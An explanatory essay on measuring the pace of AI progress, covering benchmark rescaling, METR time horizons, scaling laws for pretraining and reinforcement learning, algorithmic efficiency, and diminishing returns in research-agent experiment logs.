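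Progress on these measures can speed up while scores on individual benchmarks flatten. A model with almost nothing left to gain on an easier mathematics test can still improve on FrontierMath, and that improvement shows up on a scale that joins the two tests. The faster ability rises, the sooner models have few items left to solve on each benchmark, so faster progress can even make individual curves flatten earlier.

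On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests that WeirdML differs because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can reward models for correct ones during training. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

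The study was better suited to finding an acceleration than a slowdown. Epoch required five of the eight curves to be straight or bend upwards, and a sixth was a single straight line. Only the two made of separate segments could have shown slower progress, and neither would describe a gradual slowdown well.

An earlier method, from Ho and colleagues, was less reliable. It used a computer to find the best date for a change of slope, and estimated a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024. But in simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. April 2024 was also five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so either the date is imprecise or reasoning models were not the whole cause.

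### What can go wrong near the top of a scale

Converting scores to log-odds magnifies chance errors near the ceiling. On a test of 500 independent items, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 0.09 log-odds units, while a score of 98% has one of about 0.32. For a system that improves by one log-odds unit a year, those errors equal about one month and four months of progress.

Wrong labels cause a problem that is harder to fix, because adding items with the same error rate doesn't help. Suppose 3% of the answer key is wrong and a system misses all of those items. As its true ability rises from 0 to 5 in yearly steps of one unit, the log-odds of its score rise by 0.95, 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, so the curve flattens even on the log-odds scale.

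Rescaling to the true ceiling fixes this, but only if people know the ceiling very precisely. A score of 96% corresponds to an ability of 4.6 if the ceiling is 97%, and to 3.9 if the ceiling is 98%. If ability rises one unit a year, that one-point difference equals eight months of progress. Estimates of ImageNet's label errors differ by several points.

The choice of formula also affects how much a gain near the ceiling counts. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped logistic function with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the line fitted the scores about equally well. Under the straight line, going from 88% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 57%. Under the logistic function, it counts as much as going from 50% to 73%, over three times as many points. Another benchmark on which the same models score near 50% would reduce this uncertainty, because the choice of formula matters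 less for scores in the middle.

In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that such choices could even have produced the apparent acceleration of 2024. In Epoch's fit, benchmarks released since then have slopes that average about 1.5 times those of older ones. They also concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. METR's suite similarly combines very short tasks with a separate group of longer ones, and the trend in time horizons steepens near the point where the two groups meet. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, has no such division and showed no acceleration.

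Lewis concedes that this evidence is far from conclusive, and Epoch's explanation fits the same four results. The index already allows for some benchmarks being steeper than others, provided they all follow the logistic shape, so the change in subject matter seems the more serious objection. It would be better evidence to give models from both periods a single test, with items of the same kind that range from very easy to very hard.

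### How much depends on the choice of items

The overall trend in Epoch's index doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues recalculated it 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time. The median rise was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. Comparisons between individual models are less reliable. Several of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images. Adding more coding benchmarks would therefore tend to raise Claude's position even if the models stayed the same.

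Time horizon estimates are more sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the update lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR also changed its testing software, but reports that this accounts for relatively little of the difference. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public cut the estimated horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. Most of that drop came from a handful of optimisation tasks on which the model did unusually well.

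The suite also has few hard tasks left. None takes a person longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model completes more than half of even the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate to find its horizon, and the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve it fits.

METR's estimate of a model's time horizon can fall even when the model's results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which moves the crossing to a shorter task length.

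The time a task takes humans also doesn't track its difficulty for AI evenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems, allowing a curved relation between time and difficulty. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability rose steadily, the horizon would rise quickly through the easy range and then appear to slow down.

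Their version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a standard version of METR's model on all 12 measures they calculated, though the improvement was concentrated in systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They also found that their ability estimates, before any conversion into human time, match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. METR's trend may therefore track ability more accurately than it tracks the length of tasks AI can complete. Tasks longer than 30 hours could bring further flat or steep stretches, but nobody can know until someone builds and tests such tasks.

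### Slowing that remains after the change of scale

Some curves still bend on the log-odds scale, even when the ceiling is well known and the test is large. Either ability is rising more slowly, or the test has unusually few items at the level the systems have reached. A second benchmark can help distinguish these causes, because two independently built tests are unlikely to have too few items at the same level of ability. A shortage of items is also an unlikely cause if a rival approach keeps improving steadily on the original test.

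Some measures, such as the cost of a product or the running time of a program, have no maximum score. They may have physical limits, but item difficulty cannot explain a slowdown in their improvement.

A steady rise in Epoch's index is also weak evidence about any one research direction, because the record is the top score among models of every kind. Reasoning models already held the record, and were improving more than twice as fast as non-reasoning models, before the last of the leading non-reasoning models came out in February 2025. A judge that saw only the overall record would have missed how far non-reasoning models had fallen behind. To estimate a direction's position on its own curve, the judge would need that direction's results separately, on the common scale.

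It would also require knowing how much effort went into them, which a plot of Epoch's index or METR's horizons against release dates doesn't show.

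## Why scaling by power laws buys less with each tenfold increase

Effort is unusually easy to measure in language model training. Developers can count the arithmetic operations in a training run, called its training compute, and compare runs that differ in almost nothing else. Results improve as a power law in compute, and the exponent determines how quickly the gains shrink.

### The formula

The usual measure is the loss, and lower is better. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens predicted (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each 10% would have a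 loss of 2.30.

As training compute C grows, the loss follows

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where A and α are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because many sentences can continue in more than one way. Only the second term, the reducible part, can shrink.

With α = 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. In the table, E is 1.7 and the reducible part starts at 0.4.

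| Compute | Reducible part | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 2.100 | – |
| 10 | 0.357 | 2.057 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.318 | 2.018 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 0.283 | 1.983 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.252 | 1.952 | 0.031 |

Each tenfold increase in compute yields 89% as much gain as the previous one but requires ten times as much additional compute, so the gain per unit of added compute falls by a factor of about 11.

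A power law has no inflection point, so its gains per unit shrink from the start, whereas an S-curve speeds up first. When both axes are logarithmic, the reducible part of the loss is a straight line. The total loss starts out nearly straight, then levels off as the irreducible part becomes most of it.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made the idea widely known. It reported that loss fell as a power law in the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), the amount of training text and the amount of compute. The exponent for compute was about 0.05. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the network's depth and width hardly mattered within a wide range. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with larger budgets to train very large models on a relatively modest amount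 of text and to stop training well before the loss levelled off.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute because it learned from four times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for Gopher and the earlier GPT-3.

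*Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the error in the first advice to extrapolation from the early stages of training. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the difference between the two laws to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, combined with the small size of their models. On either account, trends that looked straight over a very wide range led to poor advice about larger runs.

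The irreducible loss is also uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69 for their text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of their data, found the published confidence intervals implausibly narrow, and estimated 1.82. Chinchilla itself had about 0.25 of reducible loss left by the first fit and about 0.16 by the second. The second estimate of the remaining attainable gain is therefore more than a third lower, though both fits use largely the same experiments. The practical advice is more robust than these estimates. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the recommended balance of text and parameters holds despite sizeable errors in the recorded model sizes.

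### Why the exponent is hard to pin down

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their power laws without an irreducible term, and over a limited range that is easy to get away with. Compare two made-up formulas:

loss = 1.7 + 0.99 × C^(−0.15)

loss = 2.66 × C^(−0.044)

As C rises from 1 to 100, the two formulas agree to within about 1%. At C = 100,000 the first gives 1.88 and the second gives 1.60, which is below the first formula's floor. Over the smaller range, a power law with a small exponent and no floor can therefore look like one with a much larger exponent and a floor, because ordinary noise in the data would hide a 1% difference.

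The exponent can also vary. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives it for kernel regression, a simplified kind of learning, and concludes that it depends on how much redundancy the data contain. Language models are far more complicated, but experiments also show different exponents for different designs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a comparison between a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and an older type called the LSTM. At 10^15 operations, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed 26 times less, so its advantage grew by a factor of about 2.6 with each tenfold increase in compute.

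This fits the finding that depth and width hardly matter, since those are small changes within one design. It is much less certain how far the advantage keeps growing. Extending the lines to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, but the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17, so most of that figure comes from extrapolating over a millionfold range.

### Steady progress while budgets grow

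As with production costs, a power law gives steady progress over time when the input grows steadily. If α = 0.05 and compute grows fourfold a year, the reducible part of the loss shrinks by 6.7% each year. After ten years, compute has grown about a millionfold and the reducible loss has halved. When the compute budget stops growing, progress stops immediately unless developers find better methods.

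OpenAI's record may contain such a flat stretch. In November 2026 its chief scientist published the loss of the company's models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the 13 models, all measured on the same unseen data from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after February 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

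According to LessWrong contributor gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then in 2026 combined the delayed increase in compute with two years of accumulated research. If this is right, the first part of the curve was flat because one important input had stopped growing, though anyone who saw only that part could have concluded that pretraining was exhausted. The steep part would partly reflect catching up, so it need not last.

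The explanation fits the timing, but gw presents it only as a default hypothesis. It would be easier to test if the chart's horizontal axis showed training compute, as Raschka would like, instead of dates. The measurement also has problems, because OpenAI used only a small amount of unseen data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which affects the loss per token.

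### S-curves in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned a reward more likely. Returns to compute seem to follow a different curve here. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to measure it in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps, and recorded the share of correct answers, called the pass rate.

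They fitted this S-curve to the results:

R = R₀ + (L − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate and L is the limit. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a limit of 60%, a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and B = 2. It reaches 28% after 2,000 hours, 40% after 4,000, 52% after 8,000 and 58% after 16,000. Doubling compute from 4,000 to 8,000 hours adds 12 points, the next doubling adds 6, and the one after that adds less than 2.

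For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The predicted limit was 64.5%, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%. With a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a shorter run gave limits within about two points of each other.

A power law fitted to the same data did much worse. When Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a limit of 100%. Dropping the first few thousand hours lowered the predicted limit to 74%, and only a fit to the late part of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours, gave the right limit. This is because the two formulas are nearly the same at the top but differ in the early part, where the S-curve is still speeding up. When C is much larger than M, the S-curve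 is approximately L minus a constant times C^(−B), which is a power law approaching a limit.

The comparison slightly favours the S-curve, because the fitting procedure only considered limits from 45% to 80% and so couldn't have produced an estimate as wrong as 100%. But the estimate was well inside that range, and it stayed at 64.5% when the early data were left out. A more serious limitation is that the extrapolations reached only two to three times the compute already used. The method also depends on stable training, and the original baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

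The limit applies to a particular model and training method, and reinforcement learning in general may have a much higher one. Storing the numbers in the model's final layer more precisely raised the estimated limit of an early version from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the limit, so training with shorter answers led at first but finished behind. A larger model exceeded the smaller one's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Some of the S-shape may also come from the mix of easy and hard problems, since a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

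Many training runs end long before the curve levels off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler rule in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, and finds that both fit the observed results almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics, but less so for coding and planning. In the example above, the pass rate rises by 12 points with each doubling from 2,000 to 8,000 hours. The simpler rule gives 64% at 16,000 hours and 76% at 32,000, while the S-curve gives 58% and 59%. Someone with data from only the middle of the run would have no good reason to prefer either forecast, although they imply opposite decisions about buying more compute.

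### When small gains add up to long tasks

Smaller gains in a measure are not necessarily worth less. The first gain in the table, a fall of 0.043 in the loss, raises the typical probability of a correct token by only about 4%. But the effects multiply across tokens, so the typical probability of an entire correct passage of 100 tokens rises more than 70-fold.

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make this argument for tasks with many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, steps succeed independently and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. It falls to one half at

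n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate per step.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Chance of completing 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.2% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 55% |

The improvement from 99.5% to 99.9% is less than half a percentage point, and on a benchmark of single steps it would look like the flat end of the curve. But with that improvement, a model that nearly always failed a 600-step task would now succeed more often than not.

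The power law still applies. Task length is inversely proportional to the error rate, so it grows quickly only if the error rate falls quickly in proportional terms. If each tenfold increase in compute cut errors by 11%, it would lengthen tasks by only 12%, and doubling their length would take about a millionfold increase. Sinha and colleagues' argument is strongest against judging progress by percentage points of accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect that more compute will keep reducing errors at a good rate.

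Their experiments tested how well models carry out a long task when they don't have to plan it. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn it was given words to look up and had to add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller models were almost perfect on a single turn. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in a single turn and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432.

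The same experiments also showed that errors are not independent. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, and models made more mistakes when the record contained more of them. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering largely removed it.

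How this changes task length depends on the task. If the first mistake is fatal, its effect on later ones doesn't matter. If a model can fix its mistakes, it can complete longer tasks than the formula predicts, unless each mistake leads to further ones faster than the model can fix them. Mistakes may also cluster in particular runs. Suppose half the runs have an accuracy of 99.9% per step and the other half 98%. The average is 98.95%, for which the formula gives 66 steps, but half of all runs would complete 111. The exact lengths in the table are therefore unreliable, although a proportional cut in the error rate will usually matter more than its size in percentage points suggests.

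A formula for task length can't determine whether 693 steps are worth ten times as much as 69. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, and this applies to loss, accuracy and task length. A user whose tasks all take 50 steps gains far less from the improvement in the last row of the table than one whose tasks take 600.

### Compute and better methods

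A power law describes how results improve when developers add compute and keep the method fixed. Past progress came from both more compute and better methods. To measure both on one scale, researchers use effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. A new method that reaches the same result with a fifth of the operations multiplies effective compute by five.

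*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of the period up to 2023, found that algorithms improved rapidly but that growing compute contributed even more. In December 2026, however, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and adds that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders' charts of capability against compute therefore contain errors on the horizontal axis as well.

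Comparisons between models with similar pretraining support the claim. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had a larger gap, scoring 127 and 149 at roughly the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Some of these gains came from additional compute for reinforcement learning, so they are not purely algorithmic. But they show that finished models can improve rapidly even when pretraining loss barely changes.

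Estimates of the algorithmic contribution vary widely. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined model designs and training texts from different years in small experiments, and found that from 2019 to 2025 better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better models cut it 3.7-fold. Together that is about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year. The experiments left out reinforcement learning and used at most 10^19 operations, so they may have missed improvements that only matter in large runs.

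Such improvements make it hard to separate the two contributions. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A developer who adopts it and increases compute gets a gain that neither change would have produced alone. Finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues' forecast assumed, and a chart of the compute used in final training runs does not include it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same labour, ten times as much experiment compute would then make software progress 2.8 times as fast.

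Confusing a compute curve with a progress curve can therefore lead to large errors. Suppose α is 0.05, compute grows fourfold a year, and better methods make compute ten times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows 40-fold a year, and the reducible loss falls by 17%. Someone who plots the loss against actual compute will attribute the whole fall to the fourfold increase and infer an exponent of 0.13. But if methods stopped improving, the next fourfold increase would cut the reducible loss by only 6.7%. A learned judge trained on that record would overestimate the benefit of a fourfold larger budget by a factor of 2.5, and correcting the mistake would require results from runs with a fixed method.

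## Why a single research direction runs out of large gains

In most research directions, people work on changing the method rather than adding compute to a fixed one, and the gains from those changes also shrink. The obstacles that hold a direction back at the start are usually gone by the time its progress slows, so the two halves of the S-curve need separate explanations.

### Why progress starts slowly

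A new direction often lacks tools. Until someone builds a dataset, software and a benchmark, each experiment takes longer, so the same people make fewer attempts. The direction may also lack other advances that it needs to work well. Convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet, date from the 1980s, but they needed large labelled datasets and fast graphics chips before one could win the ImageNet contest.

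A research approach can start slowly simply because it needs several advances at once. Suppose it needs three, and each has an independent 20% chance of being ready. The chance that all three are ready is below 1%. That chance rises to 12.5% when each advance has a 50% chance of being ready, and to 51% when each has an 80% chance. Even if the three advances arrive at a steady pace, the approach hardly works for years and then quickly becomes practical.

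New directions also have few people working on them until early results attract more. The logistic curve assumes this kind of feedback.

Research agents mostly start without these handicaps. They receive working code, a scoring program and computing power, and the language models behind them have already learned from the literature. Their progress curves therefore tend to show only the flattening half of the S. In *Agora* (Zhang, Zou et al., 2026), 13 agents spent nearly 12 days on one problem, which was to set the weights of a small language model using 141 existing models, without any training. The first scored attempt copied weights directly and did worse than random weights. Half an hour later, a different method achieved 59% of the run's total improvement.

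### Why a record flattens

People usually start with the options they expect to help most, so if their guesses are roughly right, the largest gains come early. A direction also keeps one approach fixed, which limits the number of useful variations. Once someone has found the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for a network, tuning it further gains nothing.

Record curves flatten even without these causes, as in the earlier example of a hundred attempts that differ only by luck. In that model, every attempt is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, and the nth attempt has a 1/n chance of setting a record. As Krug explains in *Records in a changing world*, this holds whatever the shape of the distribution, because each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best. The lecture notes *Extremes and Records* (2019) add up these chances to get the expected number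 of records:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

Even 1,000 attempts give only 7.5 records on average, so the waits between records become very long. After a record at attempt 50, the chance of no further record is 50% by attempt 100 and 10% by attempt 500. Very long waits are so common that the average wait is infinite, and Krug concludes that the timing of records is predictable only with hindsight.

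The size of the gains depends on how scores are distributed. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, each new record halves the remaining distance to 100 on average. If high scores become rarer by the same factor with every extra point, each new record adds the same amount on average, and only the frequency of records falls.

This model cannot produce a slow start, whatever the distribution. The expected gain from the next attempt is the average amount by which a draw exceeds the current record, counting draws below the record as zero. The record never falls, so this amount can only shrink, and the expected curve is steepest at the beginning.

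Adding more people has a limited effect on this. If the number of attempts varies from year to year, the chance of a record in a given year is that year's share of all attempts so far. When attempts double every year, the chance is 100% in the first year, 67% in the second and 57% in the third, and it levels off at 50%. Steady growth therefore continues to produce records, but it doesn't create an early period in which they are rare. A sudden influx of attempts can. With five attempts a year, the chance of a record falls to 20% by the fifth year, and if 100 attempts follow in the sixth, it rises to 80%.

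### One agent's first 42 experiments

The model needs a log that includes failed attempts, which most research records leave out. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) provides one. A single agent designed an image-recognition network over about ten weeks, in roughly 100 sequential experiments. The network was an unusual kind of Transformer that compares feature channels instead of positions in the picture, so the agent couldn't just follow a standard recipe. Each experiment changed one thing. The agent kept the change if accuracy beat the best result so far, and undid it otherwise.

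The first phase consisted of 42 attempts on CIFAR-10, starting from an accuracy of 69.67%. The table compares the results with the model of independent draws, with the starting network as the first draw. The first six attempts are therefore draws 2 to 7, and their expected number of successes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7, or about 1.6.

| Attempts | Successes | Successes expected from independent draws | Average gain per success | Error rate afterwards |
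|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 | 1.6 | 5.71 points | 7.5% |
| 7–13 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.32 points | 5.9% |
| 14–42 | 6 | 1.1 | 0.17 points | 4.9% |

The agent's first change raised accuracy by 21.41 points, 79.5% of its total improvement on CIFAR-10. The change added feedforward layers, a standard part of Transformers that the starting network lacked. The gain therefore reflects the weak starting point as much as the idea. Excluding this change, the average gain per success in the first six attempts was 0.48 points, not far above the 0.32 points in the next seven attempts.

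Measuring in percentage points exaggerates the flattening, as it did for ImageNet. Progress still clearly slows on a logarithmic error scale, where the first change accounts for 56% of the total improvement. The first six attempts cut the error rate by 75%, the next seven by 21%, and the last 29 by 17%.

Results from many other tasks show a similar decline. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) analysed public logs of AutoSOTA, a system in which agents try to improve the code behind published machine-learning results. The share of changes that helped fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards, and the average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. These figures imply that the gain per attempt fell about 20-fold, mostly because successes became smaller. The same was true of Safdar and Saadeldin's agent. A learned judge that predicts only whether a change will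 help would miss most of this decline.

The dominance of a single change seems less general. In Ji and Ding's experiments, a smaller batch size brought the largest gain in a language-model training task, but no single early change dominated in image classification or time-series forecasting.

### Building on the best result so far

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had 15 successes in 42 attempts, while independent draws would give between three and four. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap. The agent did better because its attempts were not independent. Each one kept all the earlier improvements and had to get only one new thing right.

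Suppose a system has ten switches, each with one correct position, and five are wrong at the start. Someone who sets all ten at random each time will need 1,024 attempts on average to get them all right. Someone who flips one random switch at a time, and keeps the change only if the result improves, will need about 23. The chance that a flip helps falls from 50% at the start to 10% when only one switch is still wrong, so the first improvement takes two attempts on average and the last takes ten. After that, no further improvement is possible. Building on the best result therefore makes progress much faster, but the curve still flattens as the useful changes run out.

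Other logs contain far more record scores than independent draws would give. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes 12 runs in which an agent tried to improve software for simulated social dilemmas. The agent kept 47 changes and discarded 46, whereas independent draws would have produced at most about 22 successes. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment set 232 records in 1,124 scored attempts, whereas independent draws would have produced about 7.

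However, the number of records is a poor measure of progress. The first 18 attempts in that experiment produced about 98% of the total improvement. Many of the later records came from tiny adjustments, and the gain from the last one was far smaller than the difference between running the same code on two types of chip. The best score was 1.90 bits per byte, where lower is better, while a conventionally trained model of similar size scores about 1.0, so the benchmark was nowhere near its limit. The agents had run out of large gains from the methods the rules allowed, or at least from those they thought of.

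Building on earlier work doesn't always help much. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, had language models write programs for nine mathematical problems. One method drew every program independently. Another showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully. With the same budget of $20 per problem, independent draws matched or beat a more elaborate search system on four problems, and the method that used earlier programs did so on six. Using earlier programs gave better results than independent draws on four problems, worse results on two and the same results on three. The earlier programs were not chosen for their scores, so this is only a partial test of building on the best ones. It may also matter that a language model can sometimes write a nearly complete solution in one attempt, which leaves less to gain from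 small steps.

A rule that keeps only immediate improvements can also cause a plateau. Suppose two changes each lower accuracy by one point when made alone, but together raise it by three. An agent that tests them separately will reject both and never find the combination. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent worked under such a rule, and in the later phases it built every experiment on the current best network. Its plateau may have come partly from the way it searched.

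### How much of the plateau was luck

Some of the six successes in the plateau may not have been real improvements. If none of the last 29 changes had any effect and the scores differed only by chance, about three would still beat the starting score and every earlier score in the plateau, since 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30 is 3.0. (The table gives a lower figure because it assumes that all 42 attempts and the baseline come from the same distribution.) Five of the six successes added 0.13 points or less, and one of those added 0.01, which is one image in CIFAR-10's 10,000-image test set. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every successful experiment to check the gain.

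*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that progress is overestimated in self-improvement loops because keeping the best-scoring version favours lucky scores. In its experiments, testing the starting and final versions on 64 fresh items reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, using only a tenth of the usual evaluation budget.

The largest gain in the plateau, 0.68 points, is more likely to be real. It came when the agent turned off Mixup and CutMix, two ways of blending training images. But when the agent later moved to a larger network and CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 categories, turning on mild Mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. An option's usefulness thus depends on the rest of the system, and one that failed before can help when the problem changes.

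### What ended the plateau

The agent left the plateau only after the researchers intervened. After the 42nd attempt, they gave it access to scientific papers and code repositories, let it change the network's code more freely, and told it to base its proposals on published work. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%. Of the next 21 attempts, 8 succeeded, and the error rate fell by 30%, from 4.9% to 3.4%, compared with a 17% fall over the 29 attempts of the plateau.

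Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the recovery to the wider range of permitted actions. This is plausible because the language model stayed the same, but they made several changes at once and cannot separate their effects. The rise in the success rate from 21% to 38% could also be due to chance, because there were so few attempts.

Gideoni and colleagues offer a cleaner test of the same idea. On the uncertainty inequality problem, which asks for as low a bound as possible, their search methods all reached 0.3521, only slightly better than the previously known 0.3523. When the team reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482 with the same budget, a gain about 20 times as large. The methods had all reached the limit of the original search space, so a better search method would have achieved little there.

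Human intervention helped much less in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. When progress stalled, they added a display of neglected ideas and told most of the agents to look there first. Within hours, an agent set a new record by using a part of the network that earlier attempts had left switched off. But all the progress after the intervention was less than half a percent of the run's total improvement, so there may be little left to find even when agents are encouraged to explore.

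The last phase of Safdar and Saadeldin's study suggests that an agent may need such a push because it can describe a plateau correctly and still not act on it. The agent was now working on ImageNet, where only two attempts succeeded and accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%. After the second success, it tried five small variations on the same idea, and all failed. Its notes during this stretch included advice to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation. When it finally tried a different kind of operation, that failed too, and the researchers ended the project.

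It is less clear that changing course would have helped. Before this phase, the researchers had listed five new directions for the agent to consider, and it tried a version of each. Only one, a compressed form of attention, improved the record. Safdar and Saadeldin leave open how much of a plateau comes from a lack of good options and how much from an agent's reluctance to take risks. They studied one run on one problem and had no human researcher attempt the same task for comparison. Separating the two causes would take several runs with different acceptance rules.

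### Flat directions whose papers report gains

In an agent's log, every attempt is compared with the best result so far. Published papers often compare a new method with something weaker than the best existing system. Suppose the best system for a task scores 40. One paper improves a system from 30 to 34, and another improves a different system from 31 to 36. Both gains are more than 10% and may be statistically significant, but neither system beats the best score of 40.

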